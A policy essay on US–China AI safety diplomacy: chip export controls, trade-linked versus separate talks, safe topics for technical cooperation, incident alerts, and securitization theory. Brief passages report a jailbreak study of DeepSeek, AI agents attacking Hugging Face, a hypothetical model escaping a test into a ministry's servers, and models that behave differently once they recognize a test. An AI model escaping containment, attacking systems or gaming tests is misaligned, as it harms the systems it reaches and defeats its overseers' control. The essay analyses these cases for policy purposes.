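In the United States, looser export controls and lower tariffs would please different groups. Frieden points out that tariffs tax consumers and that export controls shut companies out of profitable markets. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, so the company has much to gain from looser controls. Lower tariffs would spread smaller gains over many importers and shoppers, who are harder to organize, and American industries that the tariffs protect would object.

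### The argument for pressure

Others want Washington to tighten the controls and negotiate later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, McGuire recommended "maximum pressure" alongside a dialogue limited to safety. He rejected both loosening the controls in the hope that China would behave well and waiting for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind.

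McGuire believes that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with AI. His main evidence is that Chinese diplomats complained about export controls at the Geneva meeting. He concludes that China will not accept serious limits as long as it thinks it can catch up. He also expects it to break any agreement that Washington cannot verify or enforce.

He put the American lead at eight months and estimated that much tighter controls could widen it to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American models enough to want even modest limits on them. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, because Washington could use its superior models to catch and punish cheating.

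The estimate of the lead depends on how much computing power China can get. McGuire expected that in 2026 China would make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by buying chips under licence, smuggling them or renting them in other countries. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States strengthened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

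A rough calculation shows how an elevenfold advantage in computing power could become a lead of about two years. Suppose that the computing power needed for a leading model quadruples every year, and that the quality of each country's models depends only on how much computing power it has. The country with less would then be about 21 months behind. Under the same assumptions, a lead of eight months corresponds to only about 2.5 times as much computing power.

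The true lead would probably be smaller because Chinese companies can learn from American models. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire told Mallaby that Chinese companies gain more from this as American models improve. Tighter chip controls would have to come with measures against distillation, which Anthropic also wants.

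### How pressure changes the no-deal outcome

Tighter controls could put pressure on China by making its no-deal outcome worse, like the threatened tariffs in the earlier example. If the controls reduced China's payoff by 4, it would sign an accord that reduced its payoff by 2 to have them removed.

McGuire, by contrast, wants to keep the export controls in place and out of the talks. China would then be at −4 without the accord and −6 with it, so it would still refuse. His strategy works only if falling behind makes the accord itself worth more to China. If Beijing valued limits on American models at 3, the accord would bring it a net gain of 1 and raise its total from −4 to −3.

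The arguments for using chips as pressure and as a reward both assume that China's access to chips affects its willingness to accept a safety agreement, but they disagree about how. Supporters of a trade can argue that China loses less by accepting restraint when its gap with the United States is small. McGuire thinks China would value an agreement more when the gap is large.

In Leroux and Marrouch's model, a worse no-deal outcome can affect the terms of a deal. Two parties divide a gain of 1 on each of two issues. Leroux and Marrouch propose that the division should reflect the parties' relative strength when it is the same on both issues, and that a party's total should not change if it moves bargaining strength from one issue to the other. Each party's share of the total gain then equals its share of the combined no-deal payoffs.

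Suppose the no-deal payoffs on chips are 0.3 for each country, and on safety 0.3 for the United States and 0.1 for China. The no-deal payoffs total 0.6 for the United States and 0.4 for China, so in a deal covering both issues the United States gets 1.2 and China 0.8. If tighter controls cut China's no-deal payoff on chips to 0.1, its total falls to 0.2. The United States then gets 1.5 and China 0.5, so pressure on chips has improved the American terms on the whole package.

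But the model assumes that the two sides reach an agreement and that chips and safety do not affect each other's value. It therefore leaves out both points on which Mallaby and McGuire disagree.

Pressure through chip export controls might make Beijing keener on an agreement but Washington less interested in one. A longer lead would make American officials more comfortable without an agreement, and limits on American models would mean giving up a larger advantage. In September Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

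### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

Anthropic published its memo on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. The company argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these measures.

Part of Anthropic's argument applies even without a deal. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would give American developers time to be careful even if China refused to cooperate. Anthropic also argues in the memo that a large lead would improve the chances of useful safety talks. Bessent made a similar point in May, when he said the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China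 were ahead.

The memo cites Chinese developers' safety record to show what is at stake. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. These results are a good reason to want better Chinese safeguards, but they do not show that withholding chips would produce them.

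Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubted in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. American companies also race against one another, so a lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry.

Ding also warned that tighter controls would undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful. On-chip verification uses features built into chips to help outsiders check how the owners use them. If the controls push Chinese companies towards chips made entirely in China, Washington will have less chance of getting such features into Chinese data centres. But Beijing already distrusts American testing of the H200, so it might reject chips with verification features too.

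### The fear of permanent inferiority

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks Anthropic's strategy could damage the talks the company hopes to improve. According to Domino Theory, he says the memo does not explain how closer safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He also objects to the portrayal of Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying, and expects it to make technical talks harder.

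Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Jewish World Review. An American official who says that chip export controls are meant to make Beijing accept a safety agreement would confirm that suspicion.

China might also fear that an agreement would make its inferiority in AI permanent. This resembles the hold-up problem, except that Washington's leverage would come from its lead in AI instead of Chinese dependence on American supplies. If an agreement left China 3 units better off today but kept it from catching up, a later American demand worth 4 units would leave it worse off overall. An American president could promise not to make such a demand, but a successor could ignore the promise. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

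McGuire's own evidence supports this concern. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union. Strategists who think this way would find an agreement most dangerous when China is far behind, which is when McGuire expects Beijing to want one.

The Cold War offers some support for both views. Moscow signed SALT I after overtaking the United States in land-based missiles, while China, with its much smaller arsenal, still resists limits. Both cases suggest that a country accepts restraint more easily once it has caught up. But Moscow also agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. McGuire attributes those agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, so they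 are poor evidence that American superiority alone would be enough to secure restraint.

The effect of pressure probably depends on the type of agreement. A weaker country can accept a hotline without falling further behind, but a cap on training runs would keep it behind. Pressure might therefore do less damage to talks on warnings and test methods than to talks on limits, although McGuire ultimately hopes to get limits.

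### The rule of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on chip exports to foreign data centres that Chinese companies use to train AI models. Trump left for Asia that day and met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences to import advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The US government considers those countries more likely than most to let chips reach China illegally.

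The rule may be less strict than it sounds because it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the department does not consider a comparable security threat. But Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance owns TikTok, and both reportedly train their best AI models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The rule's strictness depends largely on whether officials limit the exemption to shopping and social media systems or let these companies use it for training too.

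The clearest sign of a split within the administration is the Commerce Department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Commerce had announced in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global chip exports, but did nothing until November. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under heavy pressure over this, although Trump still took him to China.

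The administration also appears divided over chip sales to China. In May, after Trump said that "something could happen" on chips, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, has called the administration's chip policy incoherent. A divided government has trouble using chips as a reward or as pressure, because Beijing may expect it to withdraw the reward or abandon the threat.

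However, the Treasury's role could make linkage easier. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department has now helped write a chip rule, so he is better placed to connect the two than if Commerce alone controlled chip exports. There is no public evidence that he offered in Shenzhen to soften the rule in return for safety commitments.

The meeting went ahead, and both governments continued to support cooperation on AI safety. Supporters of pressure could point out that the new restrictions did not stop the talks, while opponents could blame the restrictions for the vague results. Trivium's account suggests another explanation, that Beijing did not consider the rule a large enough escalation to warrant a response.

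A chip rule cannot slow any Chinese company's training in three days, let alone change how Beijing sees its long-term position. The timing may also have had little to do with the talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. On 13 November, MacCarthy predicted that the scandal would lead to tighter controls but not end the AI dialogue. Both predictions came true, which suggests that politics in Washington influenced the rule at least as much as strategy towards Beijing did.

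Xi also had reasons to meet Trump that had nothing to do with AI, including tariffs and the trade truce. Nobody can observe what he would have offered in Shenzhen if Washington had waited a week to issue the rule. Even Poast's comparison of 308 alliance negotiations could not rule out other explanations. A useful test of chip policy would compare several rounds of AI talks, some held after Washington tightened the controls and some after it loosened them, but the two governments have held too few rounds to do this.

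## Keeping AI safety talks separate from trade disputes

McGuire and Singer both want safety talks that leave chips out. They are recommending compartmentalization, which means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on the others. Two sets of talks can be separate in some respects and tied together in others:

- The agenda is separate if a safety meeting covers no trade items.
- The officials are separate if the people who negotiate on safety do not also negotiate on tariffs or chips.
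- The timing is separate if safety meetings follow their own calendar instead of the calendar of trade rounds.
- The technical content is separate if the safety measures do not affect the trade dispute. A rule that made each country report how many advanced chips its data centres hold would fail this test even at a meeting devoted to safety, because the figures would help Washington find smuggled chips.
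- The conditions are separate if neither government makes progress on one issue depend on progress on the other.

Two issues are linked only when one side makes one conditional on the other, so the same officials can discuss tariffs and AI on the same day without linking them. Separate arrangements do not guarantee that talks will survive. American and Chinese climate envoys had their own agenda and meetings in 2022, but Beijing still suspended their talks over Taiwan. Separate agendas, officials and calendars mainly make it harder to link issues by accident, because someone with authority over both has to intervene to link them.

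### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting on AI was mostly separate from trade. The two governments held it outside any trade round and went ahead even though the Biden administration announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods the same day. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. McGuire and Singer give similar accounts, but all four write from the American side.

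In a summary published at the time, China's foreign ministry listed the subjects as the technical risks of AI, global governance and other matters of concern to each side. It also stated that the Chinese delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides therefore agree that China raised the restrictions, but they differ on whether the subject belonged in the talks. If the agenda included other matters of concern, Beijing could regard export controls as a proper topic, and the American team had prepared for a narrower meeting than the Chinese team had.

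MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations and want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts next time. That would help the technical discussion, but it might not have kept chips out of the talks, because Chinese engineers would also have complained about export controls if instructed to.

### New York, September 2026

In New York, AI was one item in a much larger economic negotiation. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade talks with Washington, led their delegations on every issue. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported beforehand in *Scoop* that the meetings would cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues, with a flexible agenda. Washington chose Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for their experience with China rather than their knowledge of AI. A senior American official explained the choice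 by calling them "the point guys on China".

In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry says that the AI dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, and that follow-up work would stay within the mechanism. The same round dealt with tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in only one sentence of its text, despite the headline.

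Bessent and Greer also announced that day that the Board of Trade would start work (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). In a television interview afterwards, Bessent described an emergency line for AI incidents and said the two sides had discussed the truce, due to expire on 10 November. He would not say whether they had agreed to extend it, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

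| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | AI, though China also raised export controls | AI, tariffs, rare earths and other economic issues |
| Officials | American technical experts, Chinese diplomats | Bessent and He led on everything |
| Timing | Stand-alone meeting | Part of a trade round |
| Technical content | AI risks and, from China, chip controls | An incident alert system without chips |
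| Conditions | None published | None published |

The New York talks were much more closely tied to trade than the Geneva talks, yet the American proposal left chips out, and within a week the presidents had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In Geneva, the governments announced no agreement, and they held no second round for more than two years. This comparison does not show that the trade setting produced the better result, because the two meetings took place under different American presidents, and in 2026 Trump and Xi were about to meet and needed something to announce.

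### What a trade channel offers and what it risks

A channel led by a vice-premier and a treasury secretary has authority that a meeting of experts lacks. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says this matters especially on the Chinese side, where officials need a "green light from the top" before they will engage. The trade channel also meets regularly. The presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in May, but their officials did not hold one until they could make it part of a trade round.

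If AI talks depend on the trade channel, a breakdown over trade can end them too. Suppose that in a given year the AI talks have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing for reasons of their own, and the trade talks independently have a 30 per cent chance of collapsing. AI talks that depend on the trade channel then have a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent chance of surviving the year. Separate AI talks would have a 90 per cent chance, but only if the two governments started them. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the overall figure for separate talks is 45 per cent, which is lower than for talks through the trade channel. Separate talks have the higher overall figure only if the chance of starting them is above 70 per cent.

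The long gap after Geneva suggests that this chance used to be low. It has probably risen now that both presidents have endorsed a dialogue, which is a reason to start the talks in the trade channel and move them out later.

Negotiating AI safety alongside trade can also undermine measures that both sides want. An alert system benefits both countries, so neither should need a concession in return for accepting it. But a negotiator who is also bargaining over tariffs will notice that the other side proposed the system, and may withhold agreement to see what concessions it can bring. The pressure to do this is greatest just before a truce expires, when an official who needs one more concession can use AI measures as leverage. Scheduling is also a problem, because trade rounds follow tariff deadlines while developers release models whenever they are ready.

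### The case for separate talks

MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude all bargaining from the safety dialogue, not just bargaining over chips. Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to explain how they test models and reduce dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under it, each country adopts a safety measure because it wants the measure for itself, so it has no reason to drop the measure if the other country refuses to follow.

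One example is the 2024 US–China understanding on nuclear weapons. Both governments already had reasons to keep the decision to launch under human control. They negotiated when and where to say so, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander would at first limit the dialogue to a few dangers that experts can treat as technical problems. One is that models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Another is that defective code or mistaken advice from a model might cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releases could come later, once the two sides trusted each other a little more.

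They would exclude Chinese access to the most powerful American models, which they consider politically impossible. Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. They would also exclude any pressure on China to give up open weights, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Excluding open weights is consistent with the rest of their plan, but it removes the promise Mallaby considers most valuable. Bessent, however, told Curi and Caputo before the New York talks that he expected to discuss both open and closed models.

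The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Thorbecke argued that the talks should aim for visibility, so that each government knows what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Otherwise, each will assume that its rival is racing ahead recklessly and use this as an excuse to do the same. Visibility requires much less trust than a treaty. Thorbecke objected to exchanging chips or tariff truces for safety promises because the dangers cross borders whether or not anyone has made concessions to reduce them.

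On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warned as Trump arrived in Beijing that rivalry could prevent the two countries from cooperating on one of the few subjects where they still could. Xiao proposed better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of how to test models, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations, but also wanted Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival in AI. The United States could arrange the separate meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander ask for while tightening its chip controls, but Xiao's last request is harder to reconcile with tighter controls.

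Some Americans support talks for a less friendly reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is heading with AI and where it is vulnerable. Without dialogue, she argued, the United States would understand those vulnerabilities less well, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for talking without making concessions, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it a good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

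### Why Beijing might refuse

Keeping the talks separate suits a government that is satisfied with the status quo on trade. Washington controls access to chips, so it loses nothing if safety talks leave them out, while Beijing loses a chance to ask for them. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, an editorial in the state-run newspaper *China Daily* accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

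The objection is strongest for a government whose only leverage is its cooperation on safety, because a rule against trading that cooperation for concessions would leave it with nothing to bargain with. China also has rare earths, which it used as leverage in the 2025 trade truce. Beijing can therefore press for chips in the trade talks and leave the safety talks alone.

The Board of Trade apparently excludes advanced chips, and the American safety proposal excluded them too. Without a forum for its complaints about export controls, China is likely to raise them at whatever meeting comes next, as it did in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander say that any further dialogue on export controls should proceed separately. American officials who want chips out of the safety talks may have to offer such a dialogue, even if they intend to concede little in it.

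How much the objection matters also depends on what Beijing is asked to do in the safety talks. Beijing has little reason to demand concessions in return for exchanging test methods, and Singer's case against offering chips assumes this. It would probably want concessions for a ban on open weights or a cap on training runs, so talks kept separate from trade are much less likely to produce either.

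Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two principles that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV posted before the September talks. The governments should distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. The think tank adopted the distinction as a basis for the talks and warned both sides not to spend all their time on export controls and American complaints about distillation. The distinction will be difficult to draw because American officials who fear the Chinese military regard China's progress in AI as a security threat, while their Chinese counterparts would call the same progress competition.

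### Sorting topics by what they reveal

Whether separate technical talks are safe depends on the topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four ways cooperating with a rival could do harm. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose sensitive non-AI information, such as the weak points of a power grid, which experts would need to know to judge how much damage an AI cyberattack might do. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two countries wrote together.

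They applied these criteria to four areas of work:

| Area | Dangerous capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about models or computing power | Unlikely to advance, with some exceptions | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Unlikely to advance, since they record existing knowledge | Little, if they avoid national security details | Little direct harm, but states may push standards that favour their own companies |
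| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Could advance if someone puts the tools to other uses | May reveal details of national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability may help a rival | High for weapons and cyberattacks, low for bias or false content | Joint testing may give access to the models |

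Bucknall and colleagues favoured verification and protocols. Verification is a good candidate because checking a claim requires less information than investigating a system from scratch. For example, a verifier who asks whether a company trained its model on one particular dataset learns only yes or no, while an investigator who asks what data the company used may uncover a great deal. The Open Skies Treaty applied this principle by letting members fly over one another's territory only with certified cameras and other sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

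A country could still cheat by secretly weakening a verification tool it helped build. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Outsiders would have more trouble finding a backdoor in a chip than in published software, so this remedy probably works better for software than for hardware.

Cooperating on tests of dangerous abilities is riskier. Testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and these can be useful outside testing. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test of cyberattack skills also helps anyone building a model for attacks to measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues would therefore start with tests on less sensitive subjects and research on what makes any test reliable.

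These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation in each area. For example, two governments could safely agree on a protocol saying that companies should test their models, but the protocol might have no effect.

### Technical and nontechnical topics

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests avoiding technical cooperation altogether, because safety methods are often useful for other purposes. One common method, training a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it American values or Communist Party ideology equally well. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

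RAND also notes that making a technology safer may encourage its owner to take more risks with it. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. But American officials later decided not to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. More reliable AI could similarly tempt the Chinese military to use it in more places.

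That leaves subjects such as risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND was writing required some form of it. RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree on protocols and disagree mainly about verification, which RAND's advice would rule out because it is technical work. Ruling it out would be a serious loss if the two countries ever want limits, because neither will trust a verification method that the other designed alone.

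The Center for American Progress takes nearly the opposite view to RAND on research into alignment, or getting models to do what people intend. It wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment and control, and thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of it even if China did not. It argues that nobody benefits when a rival loses control of a powerful model. RAND would answer that the same research can make models more capable, and that even a few months' lead could matter. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because a method for containing a model during tests reveals much less about how to build one than a new training method does. Sheehan's suggestions in October mostly concerned containment. He wanted experts to compare how they build secure test environments and how they test models that behave differently once they recognize a test.

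Even when a topic is safe to discuss, talks may make no progress if the two sides mean different things by it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground by reading 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. About half were government policies, and most of the rest came from AI companies. The researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

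A comparison of American and Chinese documents found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works, but only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities. Both countries' documents called for testing before release, but American ones emphasized weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese ones focused more on content. One Chinese test suite listed hazardous chemicals under content security, next to gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

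Siddiqui and colleagues therefore proposed different forums for different topics. Governments would discuss tests for security risks and ways to keep models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, companies would work on labelling AI-generated content, and unofficial meetings of scholars would discuss newer ideas such as registering powerful models. This seems to assign governments the subject where Bucknall and colleagues saw the greatest risk, dangerous capabilities. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies, and their recommendations are compatible if officials discuss which dangers to test for and what result should cause alarm, but do not share the test questions.

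The American half of the comparison is out of date, because 161 of its 189 passages came from executive branch documents and the study relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. According to Thorbecke, Chinese experts have become more concerned with what AI systems can do since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. The two countries' shared concern about dangerous capabilities may therefore now be stronger on the Chinese side than the study suggests and more doubtful on the American side.

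### Incident notification

The alert channel agreed in September is a good test of these criteria, because its risks depend almost entirely on what a warning contains. Suppose an unreleased American model breaks out of a test and enters the servers of a Chinese ministry. Something similar has already happened to a company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The American government could tell Beijing more or less about such an incident:

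| Content of the warning | Use to the recipient | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| An accident has happened, and here is whom to call | A reason not to retaliate at once | Very little |
| When and from which network addresses the model got in | Officials can find the intrusion and block it | Some of the systems the model reached |
| How the model escaped and which software flaw it used | Engineers can repair the flaw elsewhere | What an unreleased model can do, and a flaw that others have not yet repaired |

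A short warning about the escape would not advance anyone's AI capabilities, but a full account might, because other developers would learn what kind of attack a model can manage and roughly how. It would help China in particular to judge how far ahead American laboratories are. Beijing could also have to share sensitive information, since if it asked for help it would have to reveal which of its systems the model had damaged.

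The most troublesome problem is that either side could misuse incident notification. The recipient could exploit a reported software flaw against others before they repair it. The sender could launch a deliberate attack and then report it as an accident. A recipient who suspects this will not be reassured by a prompt telephone call, so notification may eventually need verification, such as an audit of the laboratory's records that outsiders can check. An unverified warning is still useful in the first hours, when it could stop the other government from retaliating before it knows what happened.

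Chan's proposal of "selective sharing" would initially avoid most of these problems. The two governments would exchange limited information about incidents, including already public ones, and share more as they gained confidence. The Center for American Progress similarly wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. Discussing a known case reveals little and would show whether the two governments classify it the same way.

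The United States and China would need to agree on a standard for reporting AI incidents before an emergency. Bucknall and colleagues list what such a standard has to settle, including a common definition of an incident, how serious an incident must be to require a report, and who receives which details. The two governments could agree on these points without sharing technical secrets.

An alert channel needs more separation from trade than meetings do. Officials can put off a discussion of test methods until the next trade round, but they can't put off a warning about a model already inside a ministry's servers. The channel needs its own staff, available at any hour, and both governments would have to keep it open during a tariff war, when each is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. China's commerce ministry has placed the follow-up to the New York talks under the trade mechanism,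 and neither government has said publicly whether the channel would stay open if the trade truce collapsed.

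## What it means to treat AI as a security issue

Before the September talks, CCTV asked governments to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, would have doubted that anyone can do this from the facts alone. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he argued that an issue becomes a security problem when the people in power declare it one. Calling something a security issue is therefore an act, like making a bet or naming a ship. A minister who makes such a declaration claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block the danger.

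### The parts of securitization

Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Suppose a senator says that Chinese AI will soon be able to shut down the American power grid, and asks Congress to let the president take over private data centres. The senator is the securitizing actor. Chinese AI is the threat, and the United States is the referent object, the thing said to be threatened. Congress is the audience, and the takeover is the exceptional measure, which ordinary politics would not allow.

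So far the senator has only made a securitizing move. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's 2016 survey, *‘Securitization’ revisited*). The move would succeed if members of Congress took the danger so seriously that a takeover became a defensible proposal, even if they did not approve it.

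An audience's acceptance is hard to measure. One researcher proposed looking for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament on invading Iraq, which was the consent he needed, without winning over the British public.

An attempt to securitize an issue, even a successful one, doesn't show whether the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but Iraq turned out to have none. Conversely, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous if no official ever mentioned it. An analyst can therefore say that Washington has securitized Chinese AI without accusing it of exaggerating the threat.

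Wæver's 1995 account gives the audience a much smaller role, since elites make something a security issue by declaring it one. This account fits the chip controls fairly well. The Commerce Department issued the 16 November rule under powers Congress had already granted, so it did not have to persuade anyone at the time.

Elites can fail at securitization too. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had long treated unwanted political change as a threat to the survival of the state, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. In 1989 no one in the leadership was willing to use that pretext again to restore order, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. In the preceding decades, West German governments had tried a slower approach, removing some of what the regimes feared in the hope of leaving them fewer excuses for repression. Wæver called this negotiated desecuritization, the return of issues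 from exceptional treatment to ordinary politics, and thought it had softened the regimes even if it did not directly cause their fall.

### Routines instead of speeches

In the 1998 framework, an issue becomes a security issue only if somebody claims that it is one and somebody else accepts the claim. McDonald (2008) objected in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* that the framework covers only dominant speakers, and only the moment when they intervene. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) agreed with Wæver that people construct security issues, but thought the Copenhagen School paid far too much attention to what politicians say.

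Didier Bigo, one of the main scholars on this side, studies "insecurity professionals" such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. Through their daily work, they have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so that governments see all four mainly as security problems. Thierry Balzacq similarly found that as the European Union connected its information-sharing databases, some officials who used them came to see themselves as security professionals. Basaran found that the waiting zones governments create inside airports often rest on ordinary laws. If so, exceptional measures are a poor test of whether securitization has happened.

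Much of what Washington and Beijing do about AI fits this account better, because it doesn't require a speech by a president. A licensing officer applies export controls even if the two presidents have just had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen. Xiao (2026) lists similar measures in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. In China, the national vulnerability database listed what its staff described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

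The practice-based account has its own weakness, because if routine paperwork can securitize an issue, it is hard to say what would not count as securitization. Customs officers, for example, inspect plenty of goods that nobody considers a threat to survival. But the account helps explain why a friendly summit may change so little, since officials keep their habits and databases after the leaders go home. Many researchers now use both accounts, looking for the speech that justified a policy and the routines that keep it going.

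### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials can treat something as a security issue without naming an enemy. Wæver doubted that environmental damage counted as a security issue, partly because it is usually unintentional, while security had traditionally been a contest between wills. Later scholars dealt with such cases by separating threats from risks. Hobson and Corry (2023) explain in *Existential security* that a threat leads directly to harm, while a risk is a condition that makes future harm possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a version of this distinction from research on climate policy. The table follows that version, with illustrative examples.

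| Language | How it presents the problem | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A direct danger to survival | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or action outside the usual rules | China will use AI to overpower America, so the president must take over the leading laboratories |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions, including safety margins | A model might fail while running a power grid, so operators must test it and keep a manual backup |
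| Ordinary politics | Something to manage and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | Testing is expensive, so small companies get a lighter version of the rules |

A malfunctioning model resembles pollution in that nobody intended the harm, but a model that pursued its own goals against its developers' wishes would be closer to an opponent. Someone who expects the second kind of failure can therefore describe AI as a threat without blaming any country.

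Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language because it suits long-term regulation and international agreement. Risk language can still lead to drastic measures, because a government can never quite eliminate a risk the way it can defeat an enemy, so precautions tend to spread. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which the possibility of someone discovering a civilization-destroying technology becomes an argument for global surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also concede that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent.

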